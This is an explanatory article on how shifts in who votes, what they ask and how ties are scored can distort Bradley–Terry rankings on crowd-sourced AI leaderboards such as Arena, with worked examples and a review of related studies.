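# How changes in the people who vote distort crowd-sourced comparisons of AI models

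## How votes on pairs of answers become model scores

Crowd-sourced leaderboards rank AI models by public votes. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model. The method suits chatbots because much of what people ask them for, such as a cover letter or a holiday plan, has no single correct answer, but nearly anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

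The voters on such a site are whoever chooses to take part. Over the months, newcomers arrive, regulars leave, and those who stay may get used to better answers. Their questions and tastes may change too, so a model's score can move even if the model stays the same. Examination boards face an older version of this problem. A marker who reads essays for weeks may become stricter or more lenient, and specialists in educational testing have developed methods to detect and correct for the change. Whether changes in voters matter for AI leaderboards depends first on how scores are calculated from votes.

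### The site and the battle

The best-known leaderboard of this kind opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025. The project's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reports over 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, put the total at over 3 million comparisons by April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported more than 10 million at the end of June 2026, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. If the last two counts measure the same thing, roughly 70% of the votes arrived within about fourteen months.

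Scoring AI models is now a large business. Arena sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of its users' feedback, and its annualized revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Arena says its site draws tens of millions of visitors a month.

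The data consist of battles, which are blind comparisons of two models' answers to the same prompt. The visitor writes the prompt, reads both answers, and may ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting. The visitor can vote that the first answer is better, that the second is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site then draws new models for the next prompt. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena excludes those votes from the public rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

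Since March 2026, Arena has converted a tenth of its single-model chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these sessions have also counted toward model scores since 12 May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Visitors in these sessions can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote picks one answer over the other.

### From votes to strengths

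Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, written θ. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A and B are equally strong, the probability that A wins is one half, and it approaches one as A's strength increases relative to B's. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The formula can also include other terms, which Arena uses to adjust for the length and formatting of answers. Arena calls this style control.

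The site at first used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. An Elo rating changes a little after every game, so it depends on the order of the games, and the latest games influence it most. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, and their order doesn't affect the result.

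The Elo tradition survives in the look of the scores. On an Elo-style scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A win rate converts to a lead in points like this:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78; the base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25; and 400 times 0.25 is a lead of 100 points. A 200-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 76 percent, and a 10-point lead to just 51.4 percent. (Anyone recomputing the scores should mind the base of the logarithm. The strengths in the first formula are in natural logarithms, and one has to multiply them by about 174, not by 400, to get points on this scale.)

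The gaps near the top of a leaderboard are usually small. In the sample output that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points and xAI's Grok 4 has 1,093. That 31-point lead amounts to winning about 54 battles in 100. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Arena data for the most influential votes and found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes was enough to change which model came first. Because they chose the votes that would most affect the ranking, this result doesn't estimate ordinary error. It does suggest that an effect of a few points can change which model leads, even though the same effect would be trivial further down the list.

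### Why only differences carry meaning

The formula uses only the differences between models' scores, so adding 50 points to every score leaves each predicted win rate unchanged. The votes therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and somebody has to set it.

Arena set the zero point of its scale by choosing an anchor, a model whose score it holds fixed. Huang and colleagues report that the anchor was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, with a score of 1,114. A published score of 1,514 on that scale would mean only that voters are expected to prefer the model to Mixtral at odds of ten to one. The score of 1,124 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the sample output can't be compared with Mixtral's 1,114, because the sample code names no anchor and its scores start from a different zero. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't show that the two models are nearly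 equal.

An anchor sets the reference point for the scores but doesn't correct for changes in voters' preferences. If voters come to like a certain kind of answer more, the anchor's win rate may change along with the other models', but its score will stay at 1,114.

Since only differences between scores matter, models that have never faced each other can still be compared through common opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would win 76 percent of battles against C. For this to work, battles must link all the models into one network, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the field, explains (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Two groups of models with no battle between them would have no common scale, because raising every score in one group by 500 points would fit the votes just as well. *CoArena*,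 a design for a leaderboard of computer-using agents, describes a stricter requirement that each competitor have a chain of wins and a chain of losses connecting it to every other (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026). Otherwise, a model that had won all its battles would get an infinite score.

Arena's leaderboard has run since 2023, so many of these links connect older models to newer ones. Arena retires models when their makers withdraw them or newer versions replace them, but it keeps their battles in the calculation because they are evidence about the opposing models. A comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore rest on a chain of intermediate models, with each link judged by whoever was voting at the time.

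### Ties, "both are bad" and old votes

The basic Bradley–Terry model uses only wins and losses, so Arena needs a rule for the other two buttons. Huang and colleagues describe the rule for ties: a decisive vote counts as two wins for the chosen model, and a tie counts as one win for each side. If A wins 50 of 100 battles, B wins 20 and 30 end in ties, A is credited with 130 wins and B with 70. That gives A a win rate of 65 percent and a lead of about 108 points. Without the ties, A wins 50 of 70 battles and leads by 159 points. Ties therefore pull scores together, and the size of a gap depends partly on how readily voters press the tie button.

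The scoring of "both are bad" votes is less clear. The early Elo code, which a user quoted in *Human level representation*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gave each model half a point for both "tie" and "tie (bothbad)". Arena's current documentation does not specify how these votes are scored. LMArena describes Arena-Rank as the code behind all its leaderboards, and the example it gives feeds the whole column of vote outcomes into the fit without any special step for rejections. Each model probably still gets half a point, because a model built on differences cannot naturally represent a judgment about both answers together, but this is an inference. Other codings are possible. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaged set of Arena votes, scores "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss.

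If the old coding is still in use, a voter who finds both answers superb and calls it a tie affects the scores in the same way as a voter who finds both useless. The published scores would then not reflect how good the answers were in absolute terms, and anyone checking whether voters have become harsher would need the raw votes.

As far as Arena's documents show, old votes count as much as new ones. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the changelog has recorded every change in method since July 2025, and the changelog contains no discount for a vote's age. The closest thing to one is an exception Arena made in July 2026, when it restricted the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, to votes from 1 July onward on four of its leaderboards. Models that Arena tested before their release carry a "preliminary" label until enough fresh votes have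 come in.

Since July 2025, Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that models with many battles do not dominate the fit. The weights do not depend on when a vote was cast, so an old vote between two rarely seen, retired models can count for more than a recent vote between two popular ones.

### The assumption of a fixed strength

The Bradley–Terry formula has a term for model A and a term for model B, but none for the voter, the question or the date. Each AI model therefore has a single strength, which is the same whether the voter is a programmer in Berlin in 2023 or a student in Jakarta in 2026. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that strengths in the standard Bradley–Terry model are static, while real comparison data often vary between contexts, populations and periods.

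Arena claims in its policy that, because of the reweighting, "the Arena scores remain unbiased" however often it chooses to show each model. That is fair as long as the assumption holds. Reweighting corrects for how many battles each pair of models had but not for who judged them, because the weights contain no information about the judges. The margins of error don't account for who voted either. In the sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 1,124 has a 95 percent interval from 1,118 to 1,131, which reflects only the role of chance in which votes came in. More votes will narrow that interval just as much if the voters have changed in the meantime.

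Strictly speaking, the assumption always fails, because people disagree about answers. A fitted strength can still be useful as a sort of average over the people who voted and the questions they asked. But comparing two models becomes a problem when their averages come from different people.

Statisticians call this a confound, meaning something that differs between the things being compared and also affects the result, so that its effect gets mixed up with theirs. Suppose a baker wants to know which of two new loaves customers like better. She sells the rye from Monday to Friday and the sourdough at weekends, and the sourdough sells twice as fast. Customers may prefer the sourdough, or they may just buy more bread at weekends. She can't work out which from her sales figures, and another year of selling on the same schedule wouldn't help. If she had sold both loaves every day, weekend customers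 could have bought either one. On a leaderboard, the date can distort the comparison in the same way whenever two models collect their votes in different months.

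## When a change in the voters distorts a ranking and when it cancels out

A change in who votes can make a leading model fall behind even if no voter changes their mind, while other changes, even large ones, don't affect a leaderboard's scores. The effect depends on exactly what changed, which can rarely be determined from vote totals alone.

### Five changes that look alike

Suppose two models are frozen, meaning they no longer change, like a dated snapshot or a model with published weights. The first wins 60 percent of its battles against the second in January and 52 percent in June. At least five kinds of change could produce that drop.

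The drop may have happened because some voters left and others arrived, which is called composition change. Perhaps programmers liked the first model and many of them have since left the site. If composition change is the only cause, people who voted in both months still favour the first model as much as they did.

The same people may also judge the same quality differently over time, which is called rater drift. In testing, a rater is anyone whose judgment serves as a measurement, such as an essay marker or a visitor who votes. Detecting drift requires comparing a voter's verdicts on the same two models at different dates, which is hard on a public site. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) caution in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the voter identifier in Arena's public vote log follows a device or network rather than a person. A new employee on an office connection can therefore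 look like an existing voter whose opinions have changed.

The prompt mix, meaning the mix of topics, languages and difficulty among the questions, may have changed too. If the first model is good at code and fewer people now ask about code, it will lose votes even if nobody's standards or tastes have changed. Analysts can check this by comparing votes on the same prompts, or by weighting June's votes so that each kind of question has the share it had in January. If the win rate goes back to 60 percent, the change in questions probably caused the drop.

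Voters may also have come to like a certain style, such as long answers or bullet points, less than they did. If so, the win rate should hold steady in battles where the two answers have similar styles and change in battles where their styles differ. Style can affect scores enough to reorder a leaderboard. When Arena first adjusted its scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Style preferences can shift because individual voters change their tastes or because people with different tastes replace them, so such a shift overlaps with rater drift and composition change. It is still worth separating from them because it helps some models and hurts others, and because the site can measure the style of every answer.

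Finally, the site or the models' hosting may have changed. On 26 October 2026, for example, Arena began to count image battles from its Agent Mode in its image leaderboard. A change like that should cause a step in the results at a known date, among old and new voters alike, and one can check whether the step is larger than the jumps at arbitrary dates. Hosting changes are harder to identify, since a company can alter a model's hidden instructions or the maximum length of its answers without changing its weights. The model's results would then shift against many opponents at once, and its answers would often get longer or shorter, while the results of battles between other models would stay the same.

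In practice these changes happen together. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that different groups of users write systematically different prompts, and suggests that changes in prompts over time may reflect changing expectations. Reweighting June's questions to match January's mix might therefore also remove part of the effect of a change in the voters. The cleanest design would show the same people the same questions and saved pairs of answers several months apart. A site where each visitor brings a new question doesn't produce such data by itself.

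### Why severity drops out

Severity is a rater's tendency to judge harshly, whatever the quality of the answer. Under fairly simple assumptions, if every voter became stricter overnight, the scores would not fall and the gaps between them would not change.

Imagine that a voter checks each answer separately and either passes or fails it. Let the log-odds of a pass (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the answer's quality q minus the voter's severity s. The odds that A passes are then e^(q_A − s), and the odds that B passes are e^(q_B − s). If both pass or both fail, the voter has given no reason to put one above the other. So consider only the cases where exactly one passes. The odds that it is A rather than B are the odds of A passing divided by the odds of B passing:

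e^(q_A − s) / e^(q_B − s) = e^(q_A − q_B)

The severity cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with quality in place of strength. The table shows the calculation for an answer A of quality 2 and an answer B of quality 1.

| Outcome | Severity 0 | Severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 64.4% | 36.6% |
| Only A passes | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| Only B passes | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Both fail | 3.2% | 13.4% |
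| A's share when exactly one passes | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The stricter voter fails both answers four times as often, but A's share of the decisive outcomes, those that favour one answer, is exactly the same.

The psychometrician David Andrich published the argument in 1978 in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. He showed that in the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, the person's own parameter cancels out if we look only at cases where exactly one of two items passes. He also showed that in a direct comparison it cancels out without this selection. If a voter judges both answers lower by the same amount s, the difference between them doesn't change. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had made the same observation about handwriting in 1927, when he noted that a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens.

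Exam boards in Britain need to know whether a grade requires the same quality of work at every board. They used to ask judges whether a candidate's written work was above, at or below the standard for a grade, which works only if the judges share the same standard. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that the boards moved to asking which of two candidates' work was better, largely because a lenient judge and a severe judge can then give the same answer.

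Real voters don't quite follow the pass-or-fail rule, since someone who finds both answers acceptable can still prefer one. Chen and colleagues more realistically assume that a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches some threshold, and otherwise picks the one that seems better. They point out that this assumption alone does not guarantee that severity cancels out, because a higher threshold changes which comparisons end in a choice. If the comparisons that drop out were closer than the rest, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would go up.

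Whether the threshold cancels out depends on the random variation in how good an answer seems. Bradley–Terry probabilities arise when that variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer upper tail. In that case, which answer looks better is independent of how good it looks, so the threshold cancels exactly. With an ordinary bell curve it doesn't, and the stronger model's share gradually rises as voters get stricter. Whether the threshold cancels in practice is therefore partly an empirical question. On Arena it seems to have done so reasonably well in 2024, when Chen and colleagues found no trend in the stronger model's share even as voters rejected more pairs outright.

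### When voters disagree about which answer is better

Severity cancels because a strict voter is equally strict with both answers. A difference in taste doesn't cancel this way. Bramley says the method allows judges to differ in how harsh they are, but requires them to share an idea of what makes one script better than another. Andrich notes that a judge may particularly like one object, but thinks this is less likely with test items. It is very likely with chatbots, because visitors can reasonably disagree about whether a quick answer is better than one with the reasoning spelled out.

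Suppose model A beats model B in 70 percent of the decisive votes that programmers cast and 35 percent of those that students cast. At first, programmers cast 60 percent of the votes and students cast the rest, so A's overall win rate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 35 = 56 percent, a lead of 42 Elo points. Later the site becomes popular with students, and the programmers' share drops to 30 percent, though everyone in both groups votes as before. A now wins 45.5 percent of the time and trails B by 31 Elo points.

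Suppose that after the students arrive, a lab releases an exact copy of A under a new name, and the copy battles only B. A's score is based on the early votes and the copy's on the late ones, so the copy scores 73 points lower than A. With that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A would beat its copy in 60 of 100 battles.

Keeping old models in circulation helps. If A had gone on collecting votes at the same rate after the students came, its pooled lead over B would be 5 points, and the gap between the twins would be 37 points instead of 73. Direct battles between the twins would narrow the gap further, but some of it will remain as long as A keeps its early votes and the copy has none.

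Changes in severity can also distort the comparison when the groups disagree. Suppose that, in the original 60/40 mix, 64 percent of each group's votes are decisive. The programmers then become stricter and reject more pairs outright, so that only 40 percent of their votes are decisive. Their share of all decisive votes falls from 60 percent to 48 percent, and A's lead among those votes falls from 42 points to 13, even though neither group's tastes nor the mix of visitors has changed.

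To find out whether groups disagree in this way, Andrich recommends estimating the scale separately in groups that differ systematically, rather than in random halves of the same sample, which should agree anyway. For a leaderboard, that would mean comparing scores across languages, between new and returning voters, or across years.

Checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes can miss a change in voters' preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry can perfectly represent a shared preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Each AI model's score becomes its quality plus a bonus for its style. If voters all lose interest in that style, the bonuses shrink and the scores change, but the fit may be perfect both before and after.

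### When a vote for neither answer counts as half a win

The cancellation applies to votes that pick a winner. It can fail if a leaderboard also counts other votes, such as "both are bad". Arena's old code gave each model half a point for a "both are bad" vote, and Arena may still do this. Chen and colleagues used the same rule when they computed their own ratings from Arena's votes.

Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.7 percent of the decisive votes, and 64 percent of all votes are decisive. Both figures are close to the averages that Chen and colleagues report for frozen models. If each of the remaining votes counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model scores 0.64 × 66.7 + 18 = 60.7 percent and leads by 75 points. Now suppose, for illustration, that the voters become stricter and only 50 percent of votes are decisive. The stronger model still wins 66.7 percent of the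 decisive votes, but its overall score falls to 58.4 percent and its lead to 59 points. If the site had counted only decisive votes, the lead would have been 121 points both times.

This distortion compresses the scale, so its direction depends on the model. A strong new model that collects its votes in the strict period looks 16 points worse than an identical model that came earlier, while a weak one looks 16 points better. Models that collected their votes over the same months may well stay in the same order. Comparisons between models from different periods become less reliable, and so do claims about how fast models are improving, which depend on the size of the gaps.

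A change in the site can widen the gaps between models even if the voters stay the same. None of the votes from Arena's converted chat sessions are ties, so a growing share of them would have this effect under the half-win rule.

Exam researchers met this problem years ago. Bramley describes how judges differed in how readily they called two standards equal, and explains that a wide enough middle category almost guarantees that a study will find no difference between exam boards. The later British studies of paired scripts allowed no ties, and some organisers told judges to toss a coin if they could not decide. A leaderboard could drop its non-decisive votes, but that throws away information, because a tie is some evidence that two answers are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, 2025) recommends that designers of such rating systems reconsider what a draw means and account for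 the question's properties.

### When one strength per model cannot describe the votes

The examples so far have involved two models and an opponent. With more models, averaging over voters who differ causes another problem, even if the mix of voters never changes.

Suppose half the voters prefer A to B 88 percent of the time and are evenly split between B and C. The other half are evenly split between A and B and prefer B to C 88 percent of the time. Each half's votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and A beats C 88 percent of the time in each half. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69 percent of the time, and B beats C 69 percent of the time. The formula predicts from those two results that A beats C 83 percent of the time, but A actually beats C 88 percent of the time. On the points scale, A's lead over C is 279 points when calculated from the battles with B and 347 points when calculated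 from direct battles, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three results.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) states the exact condition that this example breaks. Each option can have a single score only if every pair's ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of two fixed positive numbers, one for each option. In the example, the ratios for A against B and B against C are both about 2.2, so the condition requires a ratio of about 5 for A against C, but the actual ratio is 7.4.

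The condition is closely related to Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the axiom's consequences for pairs on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The researchers suspected that the axiom would fail for closely related models, and labelled every pair by its family relationship before looking at any votes. They then estimated how decisive votes between related models were, compared with votes between unrelated models with the same score gap.

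Votes between versions of the same model split as if the score gap were 1.37 times as large. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3 percent. The effect was nearly as large when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week, so changes over time are not a good explanation for it.

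Differences in taste among voters could explain this pattern. If some people like the way one company's models write and others dislike it, their votes partly cancel out when one of those models is compared with another company's, which moves the result towards even. When two models from the same company are compared, their shared style gives neither an advantage, so the difference in quality shows more clearly. But similarity could produce the same pattern even with a single voter, because two nearly identical answers differ in only a few details, which makes the better one easier to pick out. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's votes cannot separate the two explanations.

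In another experiment, AI judges chose among three answers instead of two. When the choices were pooled over 200 prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer. Within individual prompts, the shift was much smaller, and its margin of error included zero. This suggests that averaging is part of the cause, though here the averaging is over prompts rather than people.

The error has little effect on the leaderboard as a whole. Correcting for family relationships between models changed their scores by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8, mostly because about 89 percent of the votes compared unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats its old one.

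A ranking can also fit the votes and still hide a disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations that choose among six models, a to f. In the first, 60 percent of people rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups with different rankings, all of which put f fourth. Both populations produce the same results for every pair of models, so they produce the same Bradley–Terry ranking, with a first and f last. But f is the favourite of 40 percent of the first population and of nobody in the second.

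A change in make-up would affect the two populations' rankings very differently. If the 40 percent camp grew to 60 percent, the ranking would reverse. In the population of ten groups, each person prefers f to two of the other five models, so f's average win rate stays at 40 percent however the groups grow or shrink. A site therefore cannot judge from the totals for each pair of models how exposed its ranking is to such a change. It also needs to know which votes came from the same people.

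Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test of whether a ranking leaves out a large group. The top k models are locally stable if no model outside them is preferred to all k by more than one in k people. For example, the top five are locally stable if no excluded model is preferred to all five by more than a fifth of people. In a simulation built on Arena data, the groups were categories of prompts, and people's rankings were scattered around the average for each category. When people within each group had very similar tastes, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking both failed the test. The top five also failed when tastes were somewhat more varied. The simulation shows that the failure can occur with realistic differences between models, but it is weaker evidence that Arena's actual voters fall into such groups.

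### Whether a shift is an error at all

A change in the voters can distort a score only if there is a correct score, and there is no correct score until somebody decides whose judgment it should represent. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining a model's score as an average over a given population of prompts. If that population changes, the correct score may change too, even if every verdict on every prompt stays the same. The same reasoning applies to a population of voters.

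For some purposes, the voter population and its standard have to stay fixed. A researcher measuring how much models improved between 2024 and 2026 needs the same standard in both years, as does a buyer deciding whether a new model is worth more than last year's. Exam boards also need a fixed standard because candidates from different years compete for the same jobs, and later candidates can fairly complain if marking has become stricter. On this view, a shift in the voters is an error that the site should remove.

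But most people consult a leaderboard to choose something to use now. If today's visitors ask harder questions and have tired of long answers, a score that preserves the tastes of 2023 is of little use to them. Andrich notes that when two groups give different relative values, the difference describes the groups and can be as informative as agreement. Chen and colleagues argue that "not all drift should be removed" and suggest that platforms report both a fixed-standard measure and a current one. Arena tells visitors that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". That sounds closer to the aim of a current measure, but it doesn't specify whether the votes should represent today's users or everyone who has ever voted.

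Even when the population of voters is fixed, the ranking can depend on how their preferences are averaged. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour A by one unit of log-odds and 30 percent favour B by three. A wins 53 percent of the votes, but the average preference favours B by 0.2 units because the minority feels more strongly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this conflict. A site that gets one comparison from each voter cannot recover the average preference, however many voters it has, because a single vote doesn't show how strongly that person feels. The original Chatbot Arena data set had fewer than three votes per user. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues for breaking leaderboards down instead, so that users can decide what counts.

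Strictness raises a separate problem for the view that shifts are signal. If today's users really find more answers unacceptable, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. A score based on decisive votes cannot reflect it, because differences in strictness cancel out. To report the change, a site would have to publish the share of "both are bad" votes separately.

The two views agree that no choice of population justifies a gap of 73 points between A and its identical copy. Both models should lead B by 42 points if the target is the early voters, trail it by 31 if the target is the later voters, and lead it by 5 if the target is an equal blend of the two periods. A leaderboard can produce the 73-point gap if it pools each model's votes from whichever months the model was active, as Arena's appears to do.

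## Who votes, and how much groups of voters disagree

In the earlier example, a model and its identical copy ended up 73 points apart because of an invented disagreement between programmers and students about which models were better. If real groups of voters ranked models in much the same order, a site could replace all its voters and its leaderboard would barely change. Public sites mostly don't ask visitors who they are, which makes it hard to measure how much real groups disagree. A study that recruits people with known characteristics can measure this better.

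### Differences by age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe one such study, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research and employs all three researchers. The participants made up 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

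Participants picked their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, they chose the better model overall or called it a tie, and also compared the two on narrower qualities such as reasoning and trustworthiness. An AI model flagged people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. The researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6 percent of the sample.

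Petrova and colleagues ranked the 28 models by extending the Bradley–Terry model with a term for ties and adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. An AI model's strength in a battle therefore depends on who is judging. Fitting all the adjustments together helps to show which trait is responsible when, say, young Democrats favour a model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. The groups disagreed more about the others. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average number of places between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank. This average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth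 in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

A small difference in preference, or chance, can produce a shift of 2.8 places, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Chance probably doesn't explain why age groups disagreed more than groups based on other traits, though, because age splits the participants into the fewest groups and so leaves the most people in each.

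The cause of the age gap is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked about different things, and the models they preferred may be better at those things. A leaderboard that gained many older voters would shift whether the gap came from their tastes or their questions, but correcting for the shift would require knowing which was responsible.

Older participants also declared more ties, which made up 12.5 percent of overall verdicts among people aged 55 and over and 9.7 percent among those aged 18 to 34. This difference hardly affects scores. If ties count as half a win, a model that wins 60 percent of decisive votes would lead by 61 points at the older group's tie rate and by 63 at the younger group's.

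Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that recruited panels reveal things that volunteer voters don't, but it has released the data, so others can check the result.

### Differences by language

Arena's public data contain no ages, but they include the language of each prompt. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, used about 89,000 decisive votes and 19,000 ties from Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each language, language family, task type and combination of these with at least 50 votes, which gave 388 rankings to compare with the global one.

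Each of the top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. xAI's Grok 4, third overall, came last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is "largely misleading".

They calculate that 72 percent of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same two models offsets each one. This is weaker evidence of disagreement among voters than it looks. If every pair of models split its votes 64 to 36, then 36 of every 100 votes would cancel against 36 on the other side, which makes 72 percent. A 64 to 36 split is an ordinary 100-point rating lead, and voters with identical tastes could produce it if the better model sometimes gave the worse answer.

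They also found five rankings that together cover over 96 percent of votes, while the global ranking covers 21 percent. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five rankings gave the winner a high enough chance of winning. This test is easy to pass. Any ranking with wide gaps between models, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote. Five arbitrary rankings with wide gaps would each predict half the votes correctly, so at least one would be correct for 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97 percent, of votes. One selected set consists of rankings from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian specialist questions. These are unlikely to be the five main groups of Arena's voters, since about half of the voters write in English.

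The smallest groups make wide gaps almost inevitable. Fifty votes spread over 52 models give each model about two battles, and a model that wins both gets an extreme score. Moondra and colleagues then tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, which flatters it. They did compare the language groups with random groups of votes, whose scores were less spread out, and this suggests that language matters. It is strong evidence only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. (Their figure of a 53 percent chance of winning for a model with a 50-point lead is also too low. On the usual Elo-style scale it is 57 percent.)

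The differences between languages are probably real, but their size is uncertain. They may reflect how well each model writes a language rather than voters' tastes. For example, Grok 4 may have written worse Arabic than its rivals. Even then, its score would fall if many Arabic speakers joined the site.

### How few votes can change a rank

Small disagreements between groups can matter because neighbouring models are often nearly tied. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 Arena votes for influential cases and found that removing just two would swap the two versions of GPT-4 at the top of the ranking. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and a surprise defeat lowers a Bradley–Terry score more than a defeat by a near-equal. Removing three votes was enough to change which models made the top five.

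Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Rankings outside AI can also be fragile, and removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games was enough to change the top team. The most robust ranking that Huang and colleagues tested was MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent. This may be because experts did the judging, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which leaves wider gaps between their scores.

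Some visitors may not care which answer wins. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, treated about 55,000 Arena votes as correct, replaced some with random votes and tracked three lower-ranked models. With 10 percent random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st. With 5 percent, however, Llama-2-13b fell to 41st. These reversals look like chance, because the models had close rivals and few battles, together appearing in less than a tenth of the data.

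With enough votes, random voting would not change the order of any two models, but it would pull their win rates towards 50 percent. If 10 percent of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 64 percent becomes 62.6 percent, and a lead of 100 points becomes 89. A leaderboard could therefore show smaller gaps between models just because it attracted more careless visitors. Zhao and colleagues say that no study has measured how common such visitors are.

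### Who turns up on a public site

The most detailed description of voters on a live leaderboard comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that competes with Arena. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the software occasionally offers them a blind comparison between that model and another. They have to register, so Scale knows more about them than is publicly known about Arena's visitors.

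The voters described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) are spread around the world but are otherwise far from typical. Of these voters, 32 percent live in Asia, 25 percent in North America and 20 percent in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7 percent are 55 or older. A college degree is held by 89 percent, and more than half have an advanced or professional degree. If age divides opinion as much as HUMAINE suggests, this pool gives the preferences of older people very little weight.

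These users liked long answers. Answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than their rivals won 67 percent of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Users also preferred richer formatting and, more surprisingly, slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI calculated these preferences for all its users together, so the results don't show whether young graduates like long answers more than other people do.

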